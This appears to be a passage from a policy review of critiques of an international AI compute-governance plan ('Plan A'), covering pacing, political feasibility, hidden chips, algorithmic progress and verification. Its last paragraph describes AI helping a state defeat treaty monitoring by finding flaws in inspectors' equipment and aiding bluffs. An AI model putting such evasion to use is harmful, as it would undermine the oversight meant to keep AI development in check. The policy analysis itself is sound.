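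Leicht (2026) points out in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what "pacing" means or how to enforce it. Wagman's warning signs would help with this, but governments would have to agree on the exact level at which each sign required action, and would need to see inside each other's laboratories to measure the signs. Inspectors would also have to detect cheating early enough for others to stop it, since nobody could penalize a state that had already won overwhelming power.

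Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A assumes the political change it depends on. Plan A's own estimates are a 3 to 15 per cent chance that it happens and, if it does, a roughly 48 per cent chance that it collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. That is about 6 per cent a year, for a plan that needs about a decade. Plan A's creators reply to such doubts that a complete pause would probably collapse too, and would have achieved less by then.

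### Hidden chips, better algorithms and stronger attackers

Even if Plan A works as intended, each country could hide the 1.5 per cent of chips that nobody traced. Alexander reports that a secret project with that much computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Cankaya's system would not find such a project, because it monitors only known data centres. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, Cankaya calls hidden data centres a very important problem but leaves the problem to politics.

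Better algorithms could shorten that decade, because they reduce the computing power needed for a given result. Suppose all of a country's chips together could train a dangerous model in 100 days. A hidden project with 1.5 per cent of those chips would need about 18 years. If better algorithms halved the computation needed every year, and the hidden project kept up with them, it would finish in under four. Plan A's openness could slow this progress, because companies have less reason to invent better algorithms if rivals can copy them, but a secret project could copy them too. Eventually a university's computers might be enough to train a dangerous AI, and then no agreement based on counting chips would work.

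Some critics say that tracking every AI chip would create a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects this objection. Monitoring data centres is much less intrusive than the cameras and microphones Bostrom imagined everyone wearing, but monitoring would become more intrusive if dangerous AI could run on ordinary computers. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable ways to check compliance with some international AI agreements, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices, which are also harder to track than data centres.

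AI could also help a country defeat the monitoring. A system that is good at finding flaws in software can find them in an inspector's equipment, and one that can recognise a bluff can probably help its owner bluff. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build monitoring that can withstand highly capable AI. *Article VII*, part of a draft treaty on AI, notes that current remote monitoring technology probably already has security holes. Its commentary argues that the longer AI advances before a treaty takes effect, the harder and more expensive checking will become, and perhaps impossible.
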